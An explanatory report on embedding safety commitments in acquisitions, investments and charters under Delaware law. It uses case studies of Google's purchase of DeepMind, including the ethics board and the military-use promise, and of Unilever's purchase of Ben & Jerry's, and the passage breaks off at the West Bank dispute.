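# Writing safety commitments into corporate deals, investments and partnerships

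## How a deal can carry a safety commitment

When a company sells itself, raises money, signs a large supply contract or changes its legal structure, it makes promises that a court can enforce. Most of these promises concern price, ownership and how the parties divide risk. A safety commitment is a promise, in or attached to a deal, about how a company will prevent harm to people outside the deal. For example, an AI developer might promise an investor that outside experts will test its models, or a manufacturer might promise its biggest customers that inspectors may enter its factories. Sellers, investors, business partners, customers and regulators have all asked for such promises.

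The value of a safety commitment depends on which document contains it, who can sue over it, what a court can order, and how easily the parties can drop it later. Much of the legal vocabulary comes from the law of Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate.

### Four kinds of deal

A buyer can acquire a business by buying the company's stock, buying its assets, or merging it into another company (Kling, Simon and Goldman, *Summary of Acquisition Agreements*, 1997). The buyer wants control and accurate information about what it is paying for, while the seller wants the price and certainty that the buyer can pay it. A seller who also cares how the business behaves afterwards has a harder problem, because after a cash sale the seller usually keeps no stake in the company and can rely only on the contract.

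A minority investment doesn't change who controls the company. The investor wants a return and some protection against decisions that would reduce that return, while the company wants money without giving up its freedom to act. In a commercial partnership, neither side needs to own a stake in the other. One supplies computing power, technology or access to customers, the other pays, and both want a reliable partner and a way to end the arrangement. A restructuring changes a company's legal form or the rights of its existing owners, as when a recapitalization changes who holds what kind of stake. The company usually wants easier access to capital, and existing holders want to keep the value and powers they had.

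These categories overlap in AI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes large technology companies that act as investors, suppliers, licensors and business partners of the same AI start-up.

### Where a term can sit

In most acquisitions, the parties become legally bound to do the deal at signing, but the money and shares don't change hands until closing. In between, shareholders vote, regulators review the deal and the buyer arranges its financing. Several kinds of contract term exist largely because of this gap.

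A representation is a statement of fact in a contract, with a remedy if it proves false. Penn State's *Seller's Representations and Warranties* distinguishes it from a warranty, which is a promise that facts are true now or will be true later, though deal lawyers tend to draft the two together. A buyer that discovers a false representation before closing can usually refuse to close, because a "bring-down" condition requires the representations to still be true on the closing day. After closing, the buyer can claim damages, but Kling and colleagues report that most representations survive for one or two years and that sellers often negotiate a cap on their liability, sometimes as low as a tenth of the price.

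A closing condition is something that must happen before a deal takes effect. A covenant is a promise to do or not do something after signing. Some covenants cover only the period before closing. Bloomberg Government's *How Buyers, Sellers Guard Against Covenant Breaches in M&A* (2025) notes that a buyer may not learn of a breach of these covenants until after closing, when the contract may leave it no recourse. A covenant about future conduct must expressly say that it continues after closing.

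The remaining terms are more typical of investments and partnerships. A consent right lets its holder block a named action by refusing approval. An information right lets its holder receive reports, inspect records or attend meetings. The law firm Nixon Peabody notes that the rights in a standard investors' agreement typically end when the company lists on a stock exchange or is sold. A board seat lets an investor choose a director. A charter provision is a rule in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state. A termination right lets a party end the agreement when a named event occurs. A side letter is a separate agreement with one investor, often about access to management.

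| Term | When it takes effect | Who can enforce it | Usual remedy | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | At signing, and again at closing if the contract repeats it | The party that received it | Refusal to close; damages | Waiver or written amendment |
| Closing condition | Between signing and closing | The party whose duty to close depends on it | Refusal to close | Waiver by that party |
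| Covenant | From signing or closing, for the agreed period | The party that received the promise | Damages; sometimes a court order | Agreement of the parties |
| Consent right | Whenever the company proposes the named action | The holder | Damages, a court order, or invalidity of the act | Agreement of the parties, or a charter amendment |
| Information right | Usually from closing until a listing or sale | The holder | A court order to disclose; damages | Agreement of the parties |
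| Board seat | On the director's election | The stockholders entitled to fill it | A vote in the boardroom; a suit if the company denies the seat | Amendment of the charter or voting agreement |
| Charter provision | On filing with the state | Stockholders and, in narrow cases, the Attorney General | A court order; invalidity of the act | Board proposal and stockholder vote |
| Termination right | When the named event occurs | The holder | An end to the holder's own duties | Agreement of the parties |
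| Side letter | On signature, unless it sets another date | The investor that signed it | As for a covenant | Agreement of its signatories |

Until recently, it was unclear how far a Delaware company could sign away decisions that the law gives to its board. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, struck down a set of rights that the investment bank Moelis had given its founder by contract. The legislature responded by adding § 122(18) to the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, which lets a company agree with a current or prospective stockholder to restrict its own actions or to get the consent of one or more "persons or bodies" before it acts. The provision does not limit these to directors and stockholders, so a contract could apparently require an outside safety organisation's approval. A term that contradicts the company's charter is unenforceable.

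The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision in January 2026. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026), the court held that the founder's rights were at most voidable, meaning they could be challenged but could also be approved later, and that the suit, filed nine years after signing, came too late. The court did not decide whether the rights were valid under the old law, but the statute matters more for contracts signed today.

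### One wish in five forms

Suppose an investor puts $500 million into an AI developer and wants outside testing before every major release. Some months later, the developer releases a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The investor's legal position depends on which of five sentences the lawyers wrote into the contract.

A deal can include the commitment as a representation, such as *"An independent tester evaluated each of the Company's major models before its release."* This describes the past, so if it was true at closing, a later untested release does not make it false, and the investor has no claim. If it was false at closing, the investor can seek damages. According to the National Law Review, these are usually the difference between the contract's value as agreed and its value on the true facts. A developer that skipped its tests and reached the market early may be worth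 no less, so the investor may recover little.

The commitment can be a closing condition: *"The Investor need not pay until an independent tester has reported on the Company's next major model."* This gives the investor leverage until it pays the $500 million. A developer that releases the model untested before closing loses the money or has to ask for a waiver. In the example, though, the release comes after closing, when the condition no longer applies and the investor can do nothing.

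A covenant can cover releases after the deal is signed: *"The Company shall not release a major model until an independent tester has evaluated it and reported to the Investor."* A developer that releases a major model without this evaluation is in breach, but damages may be a poor remedy. They compensate the investor only for its own loss, while the harm that testing is meant to prevent falls mostly on other people. If the model sells well, the investor may even profit from the breach. An injunction, a court order forbidding the release, would work better, but the investor has to know about the release in time to ask for one. The covenant therefore needs to come with an information right, such as thirty days' notice of any launch. The parties can also agree on a remedy in advance, such as a right to make the company buy back the investor's shares.

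A consent right takes a shorter sentence: *"The Company shall not release a major model without the Investor's prior written consent."* Breach is easy to prove, because the only question is whether the investor consented in writing before the release. But the clause doesn't require any testing. It only gives the investor a veto. The drafting notes to the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American start-up investors, explain that stockholders may generally use consent rights in their own economic interest. An investor impatient for revenue could therefore lawfully approve the release of an untested model. A director chosen by the investor, by contrast, owes duties to the company and all its stockholders.

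Finally, a charter provision could read, "The Corporation shall not release a major model before an independent tester has evaluated it, and any release in breach of this Article is null and void *ab initio*." The Latin means "from the beginning", and the model charter offers the same phrase for investors' vetoes because of a 2010 case. ION Geophysical had issued promissory notes without a consent that its charter required, and the Court of Chancery declined to unwind them. The court reasoned that money would compensate the investor, while cancelling the notes might bankrupt the company. In later cases, the parties had written that a forbidden act would be void, and Delaware courts refused to weigh the harms in that way.

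Declaring an act void works for notes, shares and mergers, which exist only because the law recognises them. It is much less effective for software releases, because a judge cannot recall the copies that users have downloaded or undo what they did with them. For software, a charter's advantages over an ordinary contract are that it is more durable and that more people can invoke it before a release. To amend a charter, the board must propose the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*. Founders who control both the board and a majority of the shares can therefore still remove the commitment. An investor can prevent this by demanding a veto over charter amendments, and the model charter already contains one.

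None of the five sentences defines a "major" model, and those that mention a "release" or an "independent" tester do not define these words either. A developer under commercial pressure will read them all narrowly, and it is unclear whether a limited preview, an update to an old model or a launch through a partner would count. Investors had the same problem with cryptocurrency. NVCA's *Changes to Address Crypto-Currency and Sexual Harassment and Discrimination Among Changes* explains that the association added a veto over digital tokens to its model charter because the existing vetoes did not clearly cover them. The clause covers subsidiaries, advance sales and anything convertible into a token, and a drafting note warns that managers might still launch one in their own names. The token veto is a useful precedent for a safety term because it controls a particular product. The same round of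 changes added a covenant requiring a code of conduct and an anti-harassment policy, so standard investment documents also include terms about behaviour.

### Who can go to court

Standing is the legal right to bring a claim to court. In the example, the investor has standing to enforce the covenant because the developer made the promise to the investor. Someone injured by the untested model did not sign the deal. They may be able to sue over the injury under ordinary negligence or product liability law, but that is a different claim from one that compels the developer to test.

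Contract law has an exception for third-party beneficiaries, people outside a contract who can still enforce it. In the standard example, which Raritan Valley Community College's *Third-Party Rights* uses, a husband buys life insurance and the insurer promises to pay his wife when he dies. She is an intended beneficiary, so she can sue if the insurer doesn't pay. Someone who just happens to gain from a contract is an incidental beneficiary and has no rights under it. Under the test given by the New Jersey Courts, an outsider has a right to performance only if the parties intended to give them one.

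Members of the public are usually only incidental beneficiaries of a safety term, and so cannot enforce it, because they are a large and indefinite class. RACHEL's *Third-Party Beneficiaries*, a textbook chapter, gives this as the general rule for government contracts. Deal lawyers also commonly insert a clause denying rights to anyone but the parties. Even when someone is an intended beneficiary, the parties may normally change or cancel the benefit until that person has sued, relied on the promise to their detriment, or accepted it at a party's request.

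*Ratzlaff v. Franz Foods* shows how a claim can get past these obstacles. A chicken-processing plant in Green Forest, Arkansas, had agreed in a contract with the city to keep blood, offal and other waste out of the sewers. Dairy farmers downstream alleged that the plant had broken the contract and polluted the creek running through their land. The trial court dismissed their claims, apparently because someone who lawfully puts sewage into a city system is not liable for what happens to it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court of Arkansas reversed. It held that a company can take on a duty of care towards outsiders by contract, and that a plant in breach of its contract could not rely on that immunity.

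The ruling let the farmers proceed without deciding whether their allegations were true. The farmers were also unusually well placed to sue, because they alleged that one purpose of the contract was to protect landowners downstream and that the plant knew it, and because they were a small group whose damage could be traced along a stream. The users of an AI model, or the people whom its users might harm, are far harder to identify in advance. A drafter who wants outsiders to have rights would do best to name them, state that the term exists for their protection, and say that they may enforce it. Companies rarely volunteer to do this, so it is more realistic to give the job of enforcement to a party that has standing, such as a trustee, a charity that holds shares or a public official.

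Under § 124 of Delaware's corporation law, the Attorney General can sue to stop a corporation from conducting unauthorized business, and a stockholder can ask a court to block acts beyond the company's powers. It is unsettled whether releasing an untested model in breach of a charter would qualify. The Attorney General almost certainly cannot use § 124 to enforce a covenant in a private contract.

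### Directors' duties and the public benefit corporation

A company acts through its board, so a safety commitment also depends on which goals directors may lawfully pursue. Directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, they must seek to maximise its long-term value for the stockholders, and they may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. Directors still have wide discretion over safety in daily business, since accidents are expensive and courts rarely second-guess an informed, disinterested decision. They have less discretion when the company sells control. Under the 1986 *Revlon* decision, they must then pursue the highest value reasonably available, and a board would struggle to justify accepting a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder promised more testing.

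A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, they must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery issued its first written decision on how these duties apply to a change of control. The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash. A board committee had approved a rescue that raised two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, report that the court dismissed the claims, finding the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price in a sale of control incompatible with the balancing requirement.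 So the board of a public benefit corporation can turn down the highest bidder for the sake of its mission.

The ruling doesn't help anyone who wants to compel such a board to protect its mission. The statute treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing requirement, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If the developer were worth more than $25 billion, the investor in the example would own less than 2% and could not bring the claim alone while the company stayed private.

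Public benefit status is also easier to abandon than it used to be. The statute once set special voting rules for certain amendments and mergers, including a two-thirds vote for some, but now an ordinary majority is enough. An investor with enough bargaining power can still negotiate for stronger terms in the charter. The charter may require public reports on the company's mission or regular certification by a third party, which comes close to what the investor wanted. It may also treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty, which would expose directors to personal liability from which they are otherwise protected.

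### Leverage and when it peaks

Leverage is what a party can withhold or take away to make the other side accept or obey a term. Sellers can refuse to sell, and investors can refuse to fund. Suppliers can withhold something the company needs, customers can take their business elsewhere, and regulators can refuse an approval the deal needs to close, as they do in national security reviews of foreign investment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes a good case that suppliers of computing power and skilled employees have more leverage over AI developers than ordinary shareholders do, because the work stops without them. It also cautions that when these groups hold equity, they have a financial reason to use that leverage for profit and against restraint.

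A seller or an investor usually has the most leverage just before signing, when the company needs the signature and the other side loses little by walking away. After signing, the seller or investor must go ahead with the deal, subject to the contract's conditions, and once the money has moved, the investor can only enforce the terms it already has. A supplier or customer keeps more leverage because it can negotiate again at each renewal or new order.

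A buyer's or investor's peak leverage depends on competition. Kling and colleagues observe that a buyer in an auction with several similar bids will not usually obtain extensive representations. Investors in the most sought-after AI companies now face the same pressure. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* describes financings in which founders keep control of the board and investors accept narrower vetoes, though the law firm stresses that these deals are a small part of the market and that standard terms are still the norm elsewhere. An investor who wants a safety covenant from one of these companies is competing with others who will invest without one.

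An investor can keep leverage after signing through a tranched financing, in which it pays in stages that each depend on a milestone. The association added this structure to its model stock purchase agreement in October 2025. The investor in the example could pay $250 million at the first closing and the other $250 million once an independent tester had reported on the next major model, which would make the report a second closing condition. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) reports more disputes as tranches spread from life sciences into technology deals, and advises both sides to settle in advance who decides whether the company has met a milestone. An investor who wrongly concludes that the company missed one could lose the protective rights that come with its preferred stock, because optional language in the model agreement converts that stock into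 common stock if the investor fails to fund a tranche.

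## Google's purchase of DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics and safety board and a ban on military use of their technology, and Google agreed to both. DeepMind then refused for years to say who sat on the board. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work.

### A sale with more than one bidder

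Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Elon Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy the company, he and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise money to stop the deal. Musk told Hassabis that Google's co-founder Larry Page should not control the future of AI.

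Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) broke the news that Google had won and had agreed to set up an ethics board.

The founders had a lot of leverage because they could afford to refuse. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. Google could offer far more money and computing power, but Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating to get these without losing control. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who had not seen the negotiations in detail, told The Guardian in 2017 that Google's offer was not the best one financially, and that DeepMind chose it partly because Google promised a neutral board. If he is right, the sellers accepted less money partly to get a safety commitment.

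Google and DeepMind settled the terms without any public authority's involvement. *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, a forum post that argues for reopening the purchase, notes that American, European and British competition regulators did not review it because start-ups with little revenue fall below the usual thresholds.

### What the parties signed

Efrati's report described only a promise to create a board. Five years later, Hodson reported a much stronger commitment, citing one anonymous source familiar with the transaction. According to the source, both sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. The agreement, as the source described it, gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be developed, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about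 the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

The evidence for the military term is better because it comes from Hassabis, who negotiated the sale. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes him as saying that the acquisition agreement barred the use of any technology "coming out of DeepMind" for "military or intelligence purposes." When Perrigo (2025) said in a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that Hassabis had signed a contract to this effect, Hassabis did not dispute it.

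The contract is not public, so it is unclear whether the military ban was part of the Review Agreement or a separate covenant, how long it was meant to last, and what remedy it provided for a breach. It is also unclear who could have declared that AGI had arrived, which matters because the Ethics Board's reported power depended on it.

Even a well-drafted covenant would have been hard to enforce. The founders could refuse to sell before the deal closed, but afterwards Google owned DeepMind outright. Any promise Google had made to the company was then a promise to its own subsidiary, and a parent can normally replace a subsidiary's directors before they sue it. The former shareholders might have had standing if they had signed the agreement personally, but a breach would have cost them nothing. Hodson puts the return to Thiel and other early investors at 5,000%. The people the ban was meant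 to protect could hardly have claimed rights under a contract they had never seen.

### What became of the ethics board

Isaacson writes that Page initially agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member. It met only once, at Musk's company SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the investor Reid Hoffman and a few others attended, and Musk concluded that the council was worthless. He soon co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, so at least one council member became a competitor.

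Isaacson gives no date for the meeting but recounts it before describing Musk's May 2015 conversation with President Obama. In *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind employee, who dates the meeting to 2015, calls it informal and says that the company then "effectively abandoned" the board.

Hassabis gave a more hopeful account in January 2016, when he told The Guardian that DeepMind had convened its ethics board and that it was "progressing very well." He described the board as internal and confidential, and said its purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson said that DeepMind was bringing in independent experts from outside AI, who needed time to learn the field. In 2019 a source close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

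These accounts are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the council that met at SpaceX lapsed and an internal board replaced it, but there are no public minutes, decisions or membership list to confirm this. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times over three years and got one answer on the record. Suleyman said in 2016 that he wanted to name the members (Nature World News, 2016), but he did not.

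The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, telling The Guardian that because the board was meant for long-term questions, doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly. That is a fair reason for taking time to choose members but a weaker one for hiding who they are, since the secrecy also meant outsiders could not tell if the board stopped meeting. In October 2017, DeepMind created a public ethics group, which Legassick and Harding's *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017) introduced as a response to AI's social effects. But Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) pointed out that this was not the board Google had promised.

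DeepMind's health business had more visible oversight. In 2016 Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel for the company's work with British hospitals. Its members, who included the editor of *The Lancet*, were unpaid and could speak publicly, but they had no power to stop anything. Panel member Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it did not recall this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that freedom to speak had made the panel more radical than Bracken expected.

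In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health, and the hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, and the move seemed to break that promise. DeepMind replied that none of its hospital contracts had moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. The hospitals had leverage that the panel lacked, because they were outside parties whose agreement Google still needed.

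### Project Mario

The founders also spent years trying to win back some independence, an effort known as Project Mario. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, covers these years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* says Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and interviewed an estranged co-founder.

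One proposal was a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet and three independent members. To outvote the other, either company would have needed two of the independents. This board could have handled ordinary decisions from the start, whereas the 2014 Ethics Board would have controlled only AGI, and only once it existed. But under English company law a sole shareholder can dismiss the directors and rewrite the company's articles, so Alphabet would also have had to give up some of its rights as owner for the board seats to be secure.

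Other plans went further. Suleyman writes in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that the founders wanted to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with independent trustees separate from the directors who ran the business. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) describes a request for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, on the grounds that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so this structure would have dealt with the weakness of the nine-member board. But Alphabet would have had to keep paying for a laboratory it no longer controlled, unless DeepMind could find the money elsewhere.

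The founders could no longer refuse to sell, so their remaining leverage came mainly from their staff. Many researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, according to Hodson, and Google did not want them to end up at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's scientific successes also brought Google good publicity, and Page was sympathetic.

DeepMind's finances weakened its founders' position. In 2017 the company billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. It also needed computing power that few companies could supply, which Perrigo sees as a source of Google's leverage over Hassabis. The founders would soon be free to leave with their payouts from the sale, but a source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the date back by two years. A threat to leave was only useful if Google believed it, and Hodson judged that Hassabis was unlikely to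 go. By the end of 2019 Sundar Pichai had replaced Page as Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai regarded AI as key to the company's future, which gave him a strong reason to keep DeepMind.

In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks about giving it more independence. The Wall Street Journal broke the story the following month, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces the opening of its article. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* notes that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from the lab. The Journal also reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, although the founders had asked for outsiders who could overrule Google.

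DeepMind stopped being a separate laboratory in April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, present the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis led the combined unit, Google DeepMind.

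### The military-use promise

According to Hassabis, the 2014 agreement ruled out every military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. The public commitments that followed in 2018 were narrower. Google's AI principles, as Turner quotes them, excluded weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind, Hassabis and the senior Google engineer Jeff Dean also signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Google had written its principles alone, so it could change them without anyone else's consent.

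Nover (2024) reports that in May 2024, 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop military contracts. They cited a report about Google supplying cloud services and AI to the Israeli military. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles, which no longer prohibited weapons or surveillance.

Two months later, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to build AGI. Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not prevail, and that freely available models had given everyone access to similar technology. He thought DeepMind had a moral duty to help in areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the company had always weighed benefits against harms.

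These are serious arguments for working with governments, but the last claim is hard to accept because Google had just replaced a rule against weapons with a rule to weigh their benefits against their harms. Hassabis also did not explain what had happened to the 2014 contract. Google and DeepMind may have agreed to end it, or Google may have ignored it. The 2023 merger may also have made it unworkable, since it became difficult to say which parts of a Google model had come "out of DeepMind."

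Google was one of several AI companies to sign Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in 2025, Reuters reports. It amended its contract on 27 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming the amendment, though the full terms are classified. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays a single anonymous source's claim that the contract covers "any lawful government purpose."

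Google and the Pentagon reportedly agreed that the Pentagon should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* says the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses the models. Anthropic, an AI developer in which Google owns a stake, had refused to drop similar limits from its own Pentagon contract.

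More than 560 Google employees published a letter about military work hours before news broke of the company's classified AI deal with the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google said in a statement that it was proud to support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, left in June. TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass* reports that René Mayrhofer, a Google director, also resigned and wrote to colleagues that the deal had made the decision "unavoidable".

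### A contract or a seat at the table

One explanation for this outcome is that the 2014 terms were vague and secret, and nobody could enforce them after the sale. Vagueness seems the least important of the three. The trigger for the Ethics Board's power was vague, but the military ban, as Hassabis quotes it, was clearer than most safety commitments and plainly covers selling AI to the Pentagon for classified work. Secrecy did more damage, because employees and journalists could not hold Google to a text they had never read. The biggest problem was that everyone who could in practice enforce the terms worked for Google.

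Kirsch quotes Hassabis as saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures." Turner quotes him telling his biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, meaning ones that would work even if the parties did not trust each other. He later decided to put that effort into building real trust, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

This view has some merit. If the founders had won their independence in 2021, they would have controlled one laboratory, perhaps without the money or computing power to stay at the frontier. By staying, Hassabis came to run the AI research of one of the world's largest technology companies. He has also used his public standing to call for an American standards body that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown. Mowshowitz calls the proposal good but insufficient. Nobody outside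 Google knows whether Hassabis has privately stopped or changed any products or contracts.

Turner's account of the months before the Pentagon deal is the most detailed evidence against it. He drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. They never gave him an answer. Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), adds that about 250 employees signed a petition to Dean, who was by then Google's chief scientist. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that Dean threatened to resign over Google's own deal. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but argues that the reported terms were close to the worst he could imagine.

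It is also possible that Hassabis did not try to stop the deal, since he had already defended military work in public. In that case, the deal is little evidence of how much influence he had. It does show a limit of relying on an insider's influence, which protects outsiders only as long as the insider wants to protect them. A contract is supposed to hold even after its signers change their minds.

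Executives' influence also depends on keeping their jobs. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He said the change would free him to focus on the big picture and influence what came next. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the unit, reports to Pichai. Dean left Google at the same time to start a public benefit corporation, Discovery Loop, which he said might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. Google will invest in the new company and be its cloud provider.

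## Unilever's purchase of Ben and Jerry's

In April 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to buy Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its political campaigns. To win the deal, Unilever promised that an independent board would look after the company's social mission indefinitely. That mission had more to do with farming, wages and politics than with preventing harm, but the founders, like DeepMind's, needed a way to hold a buyer to a purpose once it owned the company. Unlike the DeepMind contract, this one is public. Co-founder Ben Cohen attached all sixty-odd pages to the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), filed in the first of two lawsuits over the deal. In August 2026 a judge in the second lawsuit ruled on who may enforce the contract.

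### What Unilever promised

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and controlled it through a special class of shares. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Vermont law let the directors consider the interests of employees, suppliers and the community, as well as the benefits of staying independent. The board could therefore lawfully reject Unilever's offer, whereas a Delaware board selling control would have had to seek the best price.

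Unilever (2000) announced a price of $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total, for a business with operating income of $13.5 million. Unilever's lawyers had to design a governance structure that would set its bid apart, according to the plaintiffs' brief in the second lawsuit (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The brief quotes Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, on the permanence of the board: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

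The agreement created a board of eleven, with seven seats for "Class I" directors, who were drawn at first from the old board. A company called Meadowbrook Lane chose two more directors, Unilever chose one, and the chief executive took the last seat. Fried and Reiter report that the later articles of incorporation gave nine seats to Class I directors and two to Unilever's appointees. Directors served one-year terms, but each class nominated its own candidates and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked it to in writing. The Class I directors could therefore choose their own successors, and Unilever could not outvote them or dismiss them on its own.

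The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority of its members reasonably found the action inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give the board. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith, and made the final decision on the annual business plan.

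Ben & Jerry's also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, adjusted for producer prices and growth in sales volume since 1999. If prices had risen by half and sales volume had doubled, the payment would have been $3.3 million. The board divided this money between the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a grant-making charity, and other causes. After ten years the payments would continue unless the Foundation's work stopped being "reasonably acceptable to Unilever." The Foundation's trustees also could not disparage the company. By 2025 the Foundation was receiving about $5 million a year.

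### Who could enforce the promises

The agreement's remedies were strong. The parties accepted in advance that any breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle the other side to an injunction. This was meant to avoid an argument over whether money would be an adequate remedy.

The agreement was much weaker on standing, the right to enforce it in court. One clause gave rights only to the parties, with some exceptions. Individual directors, and any nominee whom Unilever refused to seat, could enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors. The Foundation could enforce a one-off contribution of $5 million, due just before the merger took effect, but not the annual payments. Two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, could jointly enforce promises about jobs, wages and a $5 million fund for socially minded businesses, and Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, had to pay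 their reasonable legal costs.

The list named nobody who could enforce the terms on the social mission, the brand or the annual payments, so only the parties could enforce them. After the merger, the only parties left were Conopco and Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's would have had to sue Conopco, its sole shareholder, and the agreement did not make clear who could decide to sue. The drafters had dealt with this problem for the period between Unilever's purchase of the shares and the merger, when Ben & Jerry's could exercise or waive its remedies only if a majority of its independent directors agreed. They wrote no clear equivalent for the years after the merger.

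### The West Bank decision

For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients, and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. But relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

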